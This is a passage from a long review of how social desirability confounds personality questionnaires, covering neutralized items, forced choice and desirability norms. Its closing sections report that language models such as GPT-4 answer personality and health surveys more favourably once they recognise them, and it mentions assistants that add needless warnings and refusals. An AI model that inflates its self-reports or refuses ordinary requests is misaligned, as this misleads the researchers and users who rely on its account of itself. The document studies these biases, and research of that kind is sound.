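Most of these lists contain both compliments and criticisms, as expected if evaluation has been removed. The factors are Peabody's two dimensions, found here without balanced sets. In the American data, the axes were assertive–unassertive and tight–loose. In the German data, they were rotated about 45 degrees, so one axis ran from lively and impulsive to taciturn and reclusive. The two languages therefore share the plane more clearly than the axes, so Saucier and colleagues treat the traits as positions around a circle,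 which they call the *non-evaluative circumplex*.

After partialling, the factors were almost uncorrelated with desirability, but the method more or less guarantees that. A second analysis is more informative because it extracted the factors without using desirability ratings. The researchers left these factors unrotated, so the first captured as much shared variance as possible. They then correlated the adjectives' loadings on each factor with the adjectives' desirability. For the first factor, the correlations were .94 for American self-ratings, .93 for American ratings of peers, .95 for German self-ratings and .97 for German ratings by acquaintances. For the second and third factors, the correlations were no larger than .08, except for one of .22 in the German self-ratings.

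The strongest pattern in how people rate themselves and one another, the first factor, corresponds almost exactly to how flattering each word is. This held even though the American students had rated only themselves and people they liked, which should have weakened the pattern. The correlations are across words, so they show what the first factor is about, not that evaluation explains over 90% of the differences between people. Saucier and colleagues also call the first factor a somewhat imprecise substitute for desirability, because it tends to pick up some descriptive content, often related to agreeableness.

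English and German are closely related, and Saucier (2022), in *Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology*, warns that the Big Five rest heavily on studies of Germanic languages and often replicate only partially elsewhere. Italian is a useful test because earlier research there had confirmed only the first three of the five. Di Blas, Forzi and Peabody (2000), in *Evaluative And Descriptive Dimensions From Italian Personality Factors*, found general evaluation, tight–loose and assertive–unassertive in Italian data, with closely related results from deliberately rotated and unrotated factors. *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure* (2014) merged 11 studies with 7,104 participants and also found three core components, named dynamism, affiliation and order. This supports a three-dimensional space, although the merged analysis did not separate evaluation from description.

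Saucier and colleagues used the eight balanced lists described earlier, which serve as scales for the positions around the circle, to predict Big Five scores in the American data. With all eight scales together, the multiple correlations were .87 for extraversion, .71 for conscientiousness, .68 for agreeableness, .51 for emotional stability and .26 for intellect. The scales therefore account for about three quarters of the variance in extraversion but only 7% in intellect. The figure for intellect is low partly because creativity, cleverness and contemplativeness fall in different parts of the circle and cancel out. The scales were also developed in the same data, which may have inflated the higher figures. Even so, dismissing the Big Five as evaluation would appear to discard the most descriptive information for extraversion, while intellect appears to be the trait that descriptive scales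 capture least.

### Whether acquaintances agree

If people flatter themselves in self-ratings, an acquaintance has no particular reason to repeat the flattery, so self-ratings and acquaintance ratings should agree more on less evaluative scales. Saucier and colleagues tested this on 361 Germans with both kinds of rating. They compared three types of *parcels*, or groups of six adjectives: non-evaluative adjectives from around the circle, the best markers of each end of the Big Five factors, and the best markers of each end of the first unrotated component.

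| Parcels | Average correlation between self and acquaintance | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Non-evaluative | .56 | .86 |
| Big Five | .52 | .64 |
| First unrotated component | .44 | .59 |

The order is as predicted, and earlier studies by John and Robins and by Asendorpf and Ostendorf found the same tendency. But the gap between .56 and .52 is small, and the much larger gap in the last column depends on a correction.

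The correction uses *reliability*, which here measures how consistent the words in a parcel are with one another. Less consistent parcels contain more noise, which lowers any correlation, so the correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The non-evaluative parcels had reliabilities from .50 to .84. Saucier and colleagues give .70 to .89 for the others, although one of those, for the calm end of emotional stability, was only about .62. The correction raises correlations more when the parcels are less reliable. For the adjectives between loose and unassertive, it divides .51 by about .505, which turns a moderate correlation into a perfect one.

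Saucier and colleagues caution against taking the corrected values uncritically, because perfect reliability isn't attainable in practice and some parcels may violate the assumptions behind the reliability measure. Two of the eight non-evaluative parcels reached a corrected correlation of 1.00, which is a good reason for caution, since two people are unlikely to agree perfectly about anyone. The corrected figures amount to a prediction that longer non-evaluative scales would do better, and testing it would require building those scales.

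Some of the non-evaluative parcels' higher agreement may come from the visibility of the behaviour they describe rather than from neutral wording, since they include many words for being talkative or quiet. Acquaintances can see whether someone talks a lot, but intelligence and inner calm are harder to observe. Among the Big Five parcels, agreement was .67 and .63 for the two ends of extraversion and .61 and .59 for conscientiousness, all above the non-evaluative average. Agreeableness (.45 and .44), intellect (.40 and .42) and one end of emotional stability (.43) lowered the Big Five average. A cleaner test would compare flattering and neutral words for the same trait.

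### Whether desirability is substance

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa objected in 1983 that controlling for desirability tends to make ratings less valid, because it removes true differences between people along with any flattery. Replication Index's *When personality psychologists are high* (2019) takes nearly the opposite view, treating the correlations among Big Five scales as response tendencies with little substance.

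The agreement study gives McCrae and Costa some support, because its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluation in self-ratings is only bias. If people were only flattering themselves, their acquaintances should not agree with them, yet agreement on the most evaluative parcels was .44, lower than for the other parcels but far from zero. This isn't decisive, because participants chose who would describe them, and a friend may share someone's good opinion of himself without good grounds for it. The parcels also contain some description, which could account for part of the agreement.

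Saucier and colleagues concede that general desirability is a useful predictor, even where a favourable self-rating might show only that the respondent knows what society approves of. They also doubt that every trait can have a non-evaluative measure, a limit that matters most for traits with no balanced set of adjectives. They still argue for scoring description and evaluation separately.

Saucier and colleagues compared the non-evaluative scales with the Interpersonal Adjective Scales, which also arrange traits in a circle but have one axis, from warm to cold-hearted, that mixes evaluation with description. They used each set of scales to predict 164 students' scores on the Personality Research Form, a questionnaire about 20 psychological needs. The non-evaluative scales predicted the scores better on average, with a mean multiple correlation of .48 against .41.

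| Need | Non-evaluative scales | Interpersonal scales |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | .65 | .28 |
| Order | .48 | .28 |
| Nurturance | .50 | .63 |
| Affiliation | .46 | .68 |

Neutral scales can evidently predict much. Their advantage in predicting impulsivity and order probably comes from covering self-control, which the interpersonal scales mostly leave out, so it isn't evidence that neutrality itself improves prediction. The scales that kept the evaluative warm–cold axis were better at predicting caring for others and seeking their company. McCrae and Costa's objection is strongest for these traits, because warmth is hard to describe without praising it.

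Saucier and colleagues also constructed a separate scale of 20 adjectives for researchers who need the evaluative content that the descriptive scales leave out. Ten are desirable, including "adaptable", "perceptive" and "truthful", and ten are undesirable, including "bitter", "shallow" and "narrow-minded". The eight descriptive scales together predicted it with a multiple correlation of only .15, so it adds information that they lack. It correlated .81 with the index of socially desirable responding described earlier. A high score may be self-flattery or an accurate self-description, but keeping the scale separate lets a researcher see whether a prediction depends on the evaluative score.

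## Questionnaires rewritten or matched for desirability

Statements are easier to reword than single adjectives such as "timid", which may have no kinder synonym. To find out how much skill the rewording takes, Bäckström and Björklund gave 70 psychology undergraduates 15 minutes each to rewrite ten statements about one Big Five trait, taken from a 100-item IPIP questionnaire. They asked the students to make each statement less desirable in their own view (or more desirable, if the item was reverse-keyed) without changing the item's direction. The only example they gave changed "Love to help others" to "Have a need to help others".

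Another 72 students rated the desirability of 607 usable rewrites and the 100 originals. They rated 288 of the rewrites, just under half, significantly lower than the originals. The researchers drew 99 of these 288 at random, and 127 people rated themselves on them and on 50 original items. Of the 99, 93 had significantly lower mean self-ratings than their originals. But because the 99 had already been selected for low desirability, the earlier figure of just under half is a better guide to how often a novice's rewrite works.

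The final scales had eight items each, chosen mainly because their average ratings were near the midpoint.

| | Reliability, original | Reliability, rewritten | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .86 | .73 | .81 |
| Openness | .70 | .52 | .64 |
| Conscientiousness | .84 | .81 | .75 |
| Emotional stability | .88 | .85 | .84 |
| Agreeableness | .88 | .70 | .60 |

The last two correlations are given here in the order of the paper's table, but its text swaps them. The table's order is more plausible because two agreeableness scales with reliabilities of .88 and .70 would not normally correlate above about .78. Agreeableness was also the only trait whose rewritten items failed to load cleanly on their own factor.

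The five scales were more distinct after rewriting. The first unrotated component fell from 27.8% of the variance to 19.8%, and the average correlation between traits fell from .27 to .09. The average correlation fell this far partly because three of the ten correlations, all originally positive, became negative and offset some of the positive ones. The average absolute correlation fell only from .27 to .18.

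Conscientiousness and openness correlated .02 in the original questionnaire and −.27 in the rewritten one. In Peabody and Goldberg's data, warmth and thoroughness looked unrelated because both are desirable, which offset the descriptive opposition between them. The same may be true of orderliness and openness to novelty. The result is only suggestive, because there were just 127 respondents and the openness scale was so unreliable.

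### A full neutralized inventory

*The NB5I* (Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues, 2023) presents a professionally developed inventory of 120 neutralized items. For example, "Like order" becomes "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", and "Avoid contact with others" becomes "Feel at ease even with being alone".

Bäckström and Björklund (2020) asked 50 Swedish students to rate the desirability of such items from 1 to 9. Ordinary IPIP items averaged 6.55 and neutralized ones 5.67, with items for anxiety and similar traits reversed so that high meant calm. The improvement was larger for friendliness items (1.8 points) and achievement items (1.6) than for anxiety and vulnerability items (about 0.4), which remained clearly undesirable, so items about anxiety seem hard to word neutrally.

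The same study tested whether a general factor, in addition to the five traits, was needed to explain the answers. The researchers used a fit index on which 1 is perfect and counted a gain of more than .02 as substantial. Adding the general factor to a model of the BFI-2, a standard Big Five questionnaire, raised the index from .72 to .84. For the English neutralized inventory, the index rose from .862 to .875.

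Rewriting might have changed more than the tone, but the study also included a comparison that involved no rewriting. The researchers took a 100-item questionnaire that 6,044 Swedes had answered and divided it into the 50 items with the highest average ratings and the 50 with the lowest. The general factor improved the fit by .125 for the higher-rated half and .062 for the lower-rated half. Bäckström, in *Value Neutral Items Increase the Theoretical Relevance and Practical Usefulness*, adds that the general factor grew when the researchers rewrote items to be more evaluative. Together these results make a good case that wording causes much of the overlap between traits.

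### What the neutral scales still predict

Distinct scales are of little use if they no longer predict anything. Bäckström, Björklund and Larsson (2014), in *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized*, found that an inventory and its neutralized version predicted three sets of self-rated behaviours about equally well. The original's correlations with the behaviours depended more on how desirable the behaviour was. Because respondents rated their own behaviour, the study can't show that either version predicts what people actually do.

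The 2020 study used more flattering outcomes. Its 249 online participants, all young adults who were studying, completed both inventories and scales for self-esteem and life satisfaction. These are the correlations:

| | Self-esteem, BFI-2 | Self-esteem, neutralized | Life satisfaction, BFI-2 | Life satisfaction, neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .56 | .10 | .57 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .34 | −.01 | .43 | .11 |
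| Conscientiousness | .53 | .34 | .48 | .36 |
| Emotional stability | .76 | .66 | .72 | .63 |
| Openness | .23 | .08 | .16 | .13 |

On the BFI-2, every desirable trait correlates with self-esteem and life satisfaction. On the neutralized inventory, mainly calmness and conscientiousness do, though extraversion also correlates with life satisfaction. Bäckström and Björklund regard this as better discriminant validity, since people who like to describe themselves favourably will do so on a self-esteem scale too. Alternatively, sociable people may really be more satisfied with themselves, and the neutral items may miss whatever makes them so. The correlations alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

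Bäckström and Björklund measured evaluation alone as the difference between a person's answers to ordinary and neutralized items. They found a general evaluative factor in both self-ratings and peer ratings, but the two factors did not correlate. This result is less favourable to the "substance" view than the German agreement study, whose evaluative adjectives also carried some description. However, Bäckström reports that people who evaluated themselves positively received better job-performance ratings from their superiors, even after controlling for the Big Five. The tendency may therefore affect how people behave at work, or at least how they come across there.

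### Whether rewriting changes the description

In each pair, the new sentence is more neutral partly because it describes a different motive or a stricter condition. Someone who enjoys helping may not feel a need to help. A person who likes order but can live with a mess would accept "Like order" and reject the version that begins "Am only pleased if". Being at ease alone is also different from avoiding people, since many sociable people are at ease alone.

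For some traits, the neutralized scales matched the originals poorly. Rewritten agreeableness correlated only .60 with the original, or about .76 after correction for unreliability. In the 2020 study, BFI-2 extraversion correlated .45 with neutralized extraversion and .50 with neutralized emotional stability, so it was slightly closer to the wrong trait. Controlling for the general evaluative factor changed these correlations to .47 and .31, which restored the expected order but left the match for extraversion weak. Neutral wording doesn't have to weaken the match this much, since the undergraduates' extraversion scale correlated .81 with its original. The choice of subscales is a more likely cause. The neutralized inventory measures extraversion by activity, friendliness, happiness and excitement seeking, with no subscale for assertiveness, although bold–timid was the scale closest to Peabody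 and Goldberg's extraversion factor.

Good reliability and a clean factor structure would not show that a rewritten item still describes the same conduct, because these measures can stay much the same when the wording changes. *Can't Make it Better nor Worse* compared three versions of the same items, and neither of two deliberate wording changes consistently affected reliability or model fit.

Leaving the items unchanged and separating evaluation statistically avoids this problem. Most of the studies in Erik Pettersson's dissertation, *Evaluation is a Confound in Personality Measurment* (2012), took this approach, following his work with Turkheimer on simple structure. Pettersson began with markers of personality disorder. Once he had isolated evaluation, the remaining factors had negative traits at both ends, and their overlap with the personality disorders in DSM-III, the 1980 edition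 of the American psychiatric manual, became more differentiated. In descriptions of emotion, items about positive feeling and eagerness to approach things clustered with items about anger. Angry and enthusiastic people both move towards what concerns them, but differences in approval normally keep these items apart.

Two further studies concerned prediction. With evaluation isolated, traits had what Pettersson calls more sensible patterns of overlap with naturalistic behaviour and with self-reported interests and activities. This is evidence for convergent and discriminant validity, but "more sensible" depends on what one expected, and a more sensible pattern need not be a stronger one. In the last study, which had a plainer criterion, Pettersson tested whether evaluation had obscured links between particular genes and personality, and found no support for this. The traits accounted for less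 than 1% of the variance both before and after he isolated evaluation.

### Forced choice and faking in people

No one has shown that neutral wording prevents deliberate faking. Bäckström collected data on this question but got no clear results. Employers worried about applicants faking have more often used forced-choice formats, on which there is far more research.

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) combined studies that compared forced-choice scores when little was at stake with scores from real or simulated high-stakes situations. Scores were inflated by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations when the stakes were high. In selection settings, inflation was well below that of ordinary rating questionnaires on most traits. Inflation was smaller when the statements were balanced for desirability. Scores rose more on traits that mattered for the job than on irrelevant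 ones, so an applicant for an accounting post may still be able to appear more careful than she is.

*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023), a later meta-analysis, examined two consequences of faking: higher average scores and weaker prediction of outcomes. *Mixed-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites both meta-analyses as evidence that forced choice resists faking substantially better than ratings when the statements match in desirability.

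However, matching statements for desirability can make it harder to measure a respondent's overall level on the traits. Choices between forward-keyed statements reveal little about that level, so researchers like to include *mixed-keyed* blocks, which also contain reverse-keyed statements. But when "I am hardworking" is paired with "I often come to work late", the more desirable answer is obvious.

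Li and colleagues measured this trade-off by arranging the same 60 statements into four questionnaires. Each questionnaire had 20 blocks of three statements, and respondents picked the statements most and least like them in each block. First, 2,147 people answered honestly. Three months later, 1,177 of them returned for a faking exercise, in which they named their dream job, explained why they wanted it, and imagined that the questionnaire would decide who got an interview. Everyone also rated the 60 statements one at a time on both occasions.

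| | Average desirability gap in a block (5-point scale) | Mixed-keyed blocks | Agreement with honest ratings | Inflation when faking (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.34 | 3 | .81 | 0.25 |
| Version 2 | 0.37 | 6 | .91 | 0.37 |
| Version 3 | 0.86 | 13 | .94 | 0.38 |
| Version 4 | 1.09 | 12 | .94 | 0.70 |
| Ratings | – | – | – | 0.47 |

The last two columns are corrected for unreliability. Version 4 was easier to fake than the ordinary ratings, presumably because differences in desirability are more obvious when statements appear side by side. Forced choice alone therefore does not protect against faking. Even close matching is imperfect. In *Spotting the "ideal" personality response*, Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues found that 436 respondents still agreed slightly on the ideal answer in well-matched blocks.

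Li and colleagues prefer versions 2 and 3 as a compromise, partly because version 1 agreed least with the ratings. But the ratings also contain evaluation, which may explain some of the other versions' higher agreement. The results on outcomes are consistent with this. For outcomes that people rated subjectively, personality ratings explained 24% of the variance on average and version 1 explained 14%. For more objective outcomes, such as education and wages, the figures were 8.5% and 7.2%, and versions 3 and 4 did slightly better than the ratings.

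Bäckström and Björklund (2023), in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, make the objection more general. They simulated forced choices from real questionnaire ratings by treating the highest-rated statement in each block of three as chosen and the lowest-rated as rejected. With mixed keying and 1,000 blocks, scores from ordinary IPIP items correlated between .93 and .98 with the original scales, and the traits still overlapped. They conclude that such choices recover socially desirable responding along with everything else in the ratings, and recommend neutral items in either format. The simulation assumes that people choose exactly as their separate ratings imply, but the extra inflation in version 4 gives some reason to doubt this.

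### Which differences should shrink

Suppose one respondent scores higher than another on all five ordinary Big Five scales. If the gap comes from general favourability, neutral items should reduce it most for extraversion and agreeableness, whose correlations with self-esteem nearly vanished in the 2020 study. They should also remove part of the gap in conscientiousness. In the dream-job exercise, people inflated conscientiousness most, and openness was the hardest to inflate, so neutral items should reduce a gap in openness less when a respondent is trying to make an impression.

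A gap in emotional stability will probably remain after the items are rewritten, but this is weak evidence of a descriptive difference because the rewritten items are still far from neutral. If a gap in agreeableness shrinks, the result is ambiguous because the rewriting may have removed some of the warmth along with the praise.

Differences that run in opposite directions on two traits are the ones most likely to remain on neutral items. If one respondent is tidier and the other more curious, a general wish to look good can't explain both gaps. The correlation between conscientiousness and openness fell from .02 to −.27 on neutral items, which suggests that such a contrast may even become larger.

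## Whose judgment of desirability counts

Holding desirability constant requires a desirability rating for each item, and that rating is always somebody's opinion. Saucier and colleagues balanced their American adjective lists using ratings that University of Michigan students made in the 1960s.

Norman (1967) collected desirability ratings from students in *2800 Personality Trait Descriptors*. His staff started with about 18,000 words from dictionaries and removed obscure words, words about physique, and words that express approval without indicating any particular attribute. They divided 2,800 of the remaining words into 14 lists of 200 and gave each list to a different group of 50 men and 50 women, who rated the desirability of each trait from 1 to 9. The students could cross out words they didn't know. When they used the same words to describe themselves, only about 35% of the words received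 a rating from all 100 students in a group.

Condon, Coughlin and Weston (2022) infer in *Personality Trait Descriptors* that these students were probably young, white, Midwestern and better off than average. They doubt that the students' knowledge of the words generalises to other people, and the same doubt may apply to the students' judgments of what is desirable.

### Personal liking and social approval

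More recent norms distinguish two questions that a desirability rating can conflate. For *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability*, Britz, Rader and colleagues (2022) recruited 822 American residents aged 18 to 65, each of whom judged half of a list of 500 adjectives. Some rated *valence*, meaning how positive or negative the trait was for them personally, and others rated *social desirability*, meaning how far society considers the trait desirable. Both scales ran from −3 to 3, and each word received about 200 ratings per scale.

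Across the 500 words the two ratings correlated .99, but eight words were positive on one scale and negative on the other. These are six of them:

| | Personal valence | Social desirability |
|---|---|---|
| eccentric | 0.31 | −0.30 |
| introverted | 0.06 | −0.54 |
| laconic | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| silent | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| controlled | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| indulgent | −0.06 | 0.14 |

Five of the eight describe some kind of reserve (the fifth is "guarded"), so people seem to mind reserve less than they think society does. The differences are small but run in the same direction, so a researcher who built several balanced sets about talkativeness could get a consistent imbalance by choosing the wrong norm.

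An average can also hide disagreement. The average social desirability rating for "controlled" is almost exactly neutral, but the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.83, compared with 0.73 for "trustworthy". Many raters evidently thought society approves of being controlled, while many others thought it disapproves. A respondent may therefore have a clear idea of which answer looks good even when the average rating is zero.

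### Ratings made by language models

Human desirability norms exist mostly for single adjectives, while questionnaires use statements, so Okada and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate 100 IPIP statements. The instructions, taken from studies with human judges, asked "how desirable you think each trait or characteristic is for an adult person", from 1 to 9. Each request contained 25 statements. Each model rated every statement 30 times, in a new random order each time, and the researchers averaged the 60 ratings of each statement. "Respect others" scored 9.00, "Don't talk a lot" 4.98 and "Cut others to pieces" 1.00.

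The two models' average ratings correlated at .993. To compare the models with people, Okada and colleagues also had both models rate 100 adjectives drawn at random from Britz and colleagues' list. Each model's average ratings correlated at .950 with the human ratings of social desirability.

The correlation of .95 between model and human ratings is high, but the words range from "racist" to "trustworthy", and almost any sensible judge would rate the extremes correctly. Given the spread of the human ratings, this correlation still leaves a typical discrepancy of about 0.7 points per word on a 1 to 9 scale. Okada and colleagues used the model ratings to pair statements for a forced-choice questionnaire. The ratings of paired statements differed by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most. If the models judge statements about as well as adjectives, human judges could easily rate the statements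 in some of these pairs half a point or more apart.

The agreement between the models shows that the ratings are reproducible. It is much weaker evidence that the ratings are right, because the two models probably learned from similar text and similar human preferences, and so may share the same errors. Both models also answered the same question, and if "an adult person" is the wrong thing to ask about, agreement among any number of models would not show that the ratings are right. Okada and colleagues warn that desirability depends on culture and context and that ratings may reflect majority norms. They recommend collecting new ratings for each new language, culture or domain.

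There is still a good argument for using model ratings. If the aim is to correct for a model's tendency to pick whatever sounds good, the relevant standard is what that model treats as good, even where people would disagree. Its own ratings might then be better than human ones, provided it applies the same standard when it answers about itself. Okada and colleagues had models answer as fictional people, so a norm for adults was reasonable there. That norm is harder to justify when the questionnaire is about the model itself.

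### A good person and a good assistant

Some traits, such as self-confidence, mainly benefit the person who has them, while others, such as patience, mainly benefit other people. Users are likely to judge an assistant by what it does for them. Usefulness and likeability can differ even in people, and *Désirabilité et utilité sociale de 308 adjectifs de personnalité et 297 professions* (Le Barbenchon, Cambon and Lavigne, 2005) provides separate norms for desirability and social utility.

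The desirability of caution can change with the task, even for one assistant. A cautious driver protects himself and everyone else on the road. In a chatbot, caution often means warnings and refusals that inconvenience the user. Someone asking how to remove a wine stain may find such an assistant timid. But a user who has given it permission to delete files may want more caution than he would expect from a colleague.

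Modesty has a similar problem. People who play down their abilities can be pleasant company, but an assistant that does so misinforms its user about what it can do. Admitting that an answer may be wrong is also modest, but useful. Two raters could give "modest" very different scores because they had different behaviour in mind.

GPT-5 and Gemini rated the desirability of several assertiveness items in an adult person, putting "Keep in the background" at 4.70, "Need a push to get started" at 2.78 and "Contradict others" at 3.23. An assistant is more or less expected to keep in the background, and most assistants start work only when someone asks them to. An assistant also needs to contradict a user who has made a mistake in a calculation. All three statements are probably more acceptable in an assistant than in a person, although the first two describe low assertiveness and the third describes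 high assertiveness.

"Unemotional" is a mild criticism of a friend but may be reassuring in an assistant, at least to users who don't want a companion. "Often feel blue" had a desirability rating of 1.63 for a person. An assistant might reject it because it sounds bad, because the assistant's answers are consistently cheerful, or because it was trained to deny having moods. Matching for desirability controls only for the first reason.

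Testing these expectations requires ratings of assistants. The simplest study would have the same judges rate the desirability of the same items twice, once "for an adult person" and once "for an AI assistant" with a specified job. Users and developers should rate separately, since developers may value refusals that users find annoying.

The forced-choice pairs show what could go wrong without such ratings. "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" both scored 8.07 for desirability in a person. Doing tasks promptly is an assistant's purpose, while making friends is at best optional, so an assistant that prefers the first statement may only be choosing the one that makes an assistant look better. Another pair matches "Don't talk a lot", which scored 4.98, with a statement that too much tax money goes to support artists, which scored 4.90. A model that avoids political opinions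 would probably choose the first, however much it talks.

The same can happen to a balanced set. Suppose judges rated the four words as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Desirability in a person | Desirability in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| timid | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| bold | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| rash | 3.2 | 2.4 |

In a person, the words for holding back and the words for going ahead both have an average desirability of 4.7. In an assistant, they average 5.2 and 4.0, an imbalance of 1.2. Suppose two models have no real lean towards caution or boldness and answer by the assistant standard, with evaluative contrasts (E) of 4 and 1. The favourable words are 3.2 points more desirable in an assistant than the unfavourable ones, so the first model's ratings rise by 4 / 3.2 = 1.25 for each point of desirability and the second's by 0.31. Multiplying these rates by the imbalance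 gives descriptive contrasts (D) of 1.5 and about 0.4. A researcher using the norms for people would think the set of words was balanced and wrongly conclude that the first model was more cautious.

One can also work backwards and ask how large an imbalance would explain away a result:

imbalance needed = 3.2 × (gap in D / gap in E)

If two models differ by 0.5 in D and 3 in E, an imbalance of about 0.5 is enough, and a shift of that size between person and assistant is quite plausible. If they differ by 2 in D and only 1 in E, the imbalance would have to be 6.4 points, which is hardly possible. Some findings can therefore hold even when there is considerable uncertainty about the right norm.

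### Reading evaluation from word embeddings

Another approach uses human ratings of words instead of ratings of the questionnaire items. A *word embedding* represents each word as a list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, used existing ratings of 13,915 words to find the direction in the embedding space that runs from unpleasant to pleasant words.

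Plisiecki then found a direction for each Big Five trait, using a 300-item IPIP questionnaire that 307,313 people had completed. Each trait had 60 items. The direction runs from the wording of items that correlate negatively with the trait score towards the wording of items that correlate positively. The cosine between this direction and the pleasantness direction gives the trait's valence, which is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. The same method gave values for narrower traits, called *facets*:

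| Big Five trait | Valence | Selected facet | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .42 | Cautiousness | .16 |
| Openness | .32 | Emotionality | .14 |
| Agreeableness | .16 | Modesty | −.11 |
| Extraversion | .14 | Assertiveness | −.12 |
| Neuroticism | −.21 | | |

The signs for the five broad traits are as expected, but the sizes are less convincing. Agreeableness is far less positive than conscientiousness, whereas warm–cold and thorough–careless were almost equally evaluative in Peabody and Goldberg's ratings. The statistical model for agreeableness was not significant, so its .16 means little. Plisiecki calls the facet results exploratory because each comes from only ten items. Of the four facets in the table, only emotionality had a significant model.

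A larger problem is that items can describe desirable conduct in unpleasant words, or the reverse. Sympathy has a valence of −.13, perhaps because its items mention other people's misfortunes. Vulnerability, a facet of neuroticism, has a valence of .10, though few people would consider it desirable. The method also largely ignores negation, so it treats "Am not easily bothered by things" much like its opposite. GPT-5 and Gemini rated that statement 8.07 on average, evidently taking the "not" into account. Embeddings might help to flag strongly worded items, but they can't replace ratings of whole statements, and they don't settle whether those statements describe a person or an assistant.

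### Honesty and kindness

Peabody left achievement and affiliation out of his 1967 study because some of the words needed for a balanced set don't exist, a problem that better ratings cannot fix. A balanced set works best for conduct that people can overdo as well as neglect, such as taking risks. It works less well for competence, because it is hard to be too competent.

For honesty, a first attempt might look like this:

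| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | honest | tactless |
| Does not tell the truth | tactful | deceitful |

This fails because tactful people need not lie, and a tactless person may lie constantly. Replacing "honest" with "frank" and "deceitful" with "evasive" makes a much better set, but the new set measures directness rather than honesty. It would place a model that never lies and breaks bad news gently on the tactful side.

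The missing word is a favorable term for someone who lies. To match "honest", it would have to be strongly favorable, since "honest" had an average valence of 2.58 in the ratings by Britz and colleagues, among the highest of all 500 words. "Shrewd" is flattering but does not imply lying, and "crafty" is hardly flattering enough. The words closest in meaning to "honest" don't help either. Peabody and Goldberg report that when four judges rated how similar trait words are in meaning, honest–dishonest formed a factor with moral–immoral and fair–unfair.

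Kindness does slightly better. "Kind", "soft", "firm" and "cruel" don't form a proper set, because a parent can be both kind and firm. Replacing "kind" with "lenient" and "cruel" with "harsh" gives four words that fit together, but they measure how strict someone is, not whether that person cares about anyone's welfare.

If model A rates its own honesty higher than model B rates its own, a balanced set of items cannot show whether A is describing different conduct or only answering more favourably. The difference in conduct may be real, but the self-ratings alone do not support a finding about honesty distinct from a tendency to answer favourably.

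The rating scale is often too short to show whether A's lead on honesty or kindness is larger than we would predict from how much more favourably it answers on other balanced sets. On a 1 to 9 desirability scale, human raters put "kind" at about 8.3 and "cruel" at about 1.4. If a model's ratings rise by 1.25 per point of desirability, favourability alone predicts a gap of 8.6 between the two words, but a 1 to 7 rating scale allows a gap of only 6. The model would therefore give the most flattering answers possible whether or not it was unusually kind.

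Since "honest" and "kind" are both highly desirable, a forced choice between them could show which one a model puts first, but not how honest it is. To measure honesty, a researcher would have to put the model in situations where the truth is unwelcome and count its false statements.

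## Experiments that tell models to look good

People who fill in a personality test usually know that it is one. A language model that receives a single statement and a request for a number has less to go on, and researchers can control how much the prompt reveals. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, did this with a 100-item IPIP questionnaire. They split it into batches of 1 to 20 statements and started a new session for each batch, so the model never had access to earlier statements. The main experiment did not ask for a good impression. These are GPT-4's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

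| | One statement at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction people approve of. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to the 88th percentile. Two laboratories could therefore give GPT-4 the same questionnaire in different batches and report quite different personalities.

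The size of the effect varied between models. Presenting ten statements at a time instead of one shifted GPT-4's scores by 1.06 human standard deviations, Llama 3's by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62, GPT-3.5's by 0.48 and Llama 2's by 0.18, with PaLM 2, text-davinci-002 and Claude 3 Haiku between 0.29 and 0.37. Batch size therefore affects comparisons between models. In raw points, Llama 3 moved 0.67 and Llama 2 moved 0.12, so the gap between them on an average trait changes by about half a point.

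Salecha and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The bias was about as large when they paraphrased the statements, and neither the order of the statements nor the randomness of the model's output made much difference. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, may explain part of the shift. GPT-4's scores moved by 0.76 points when every item was forward-keyed, but by only 0.37 when every item was reverse-keyed, with negations in the wording. Averaging the two versions should roughly cancel acquiescence, and still leaves a shift of about 0.57. Negated sentences may also be harder for a model to answer consistently.

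When researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers became more favourable even with one statement per prompt. The shift was about as large as with five statements and no explanation, which suggests that the effect was not just due to longer prompts. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five randomly chosen statements more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 managed 55% and GPT-3.5 45%, and their answers shifted less than those of GPT-4 and Llama 3.

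These models are now several generations old. Later work has looked for the batch effect elsewhere and found a likely source of the favourable slant. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The comparison suggested that this training shifts Big Five scores towards desirable traits, as Johannes Eichstaedt, one of Salecha's co-authors, had suspected.

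### The same effect in health questionnaires

In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked four models to answer standard questionnaires as a random member of the public. The questionnaires covered anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle, and the models received each one either one item per request or all at once. Each average below comes from 100 trials, and a higher score means worse health.

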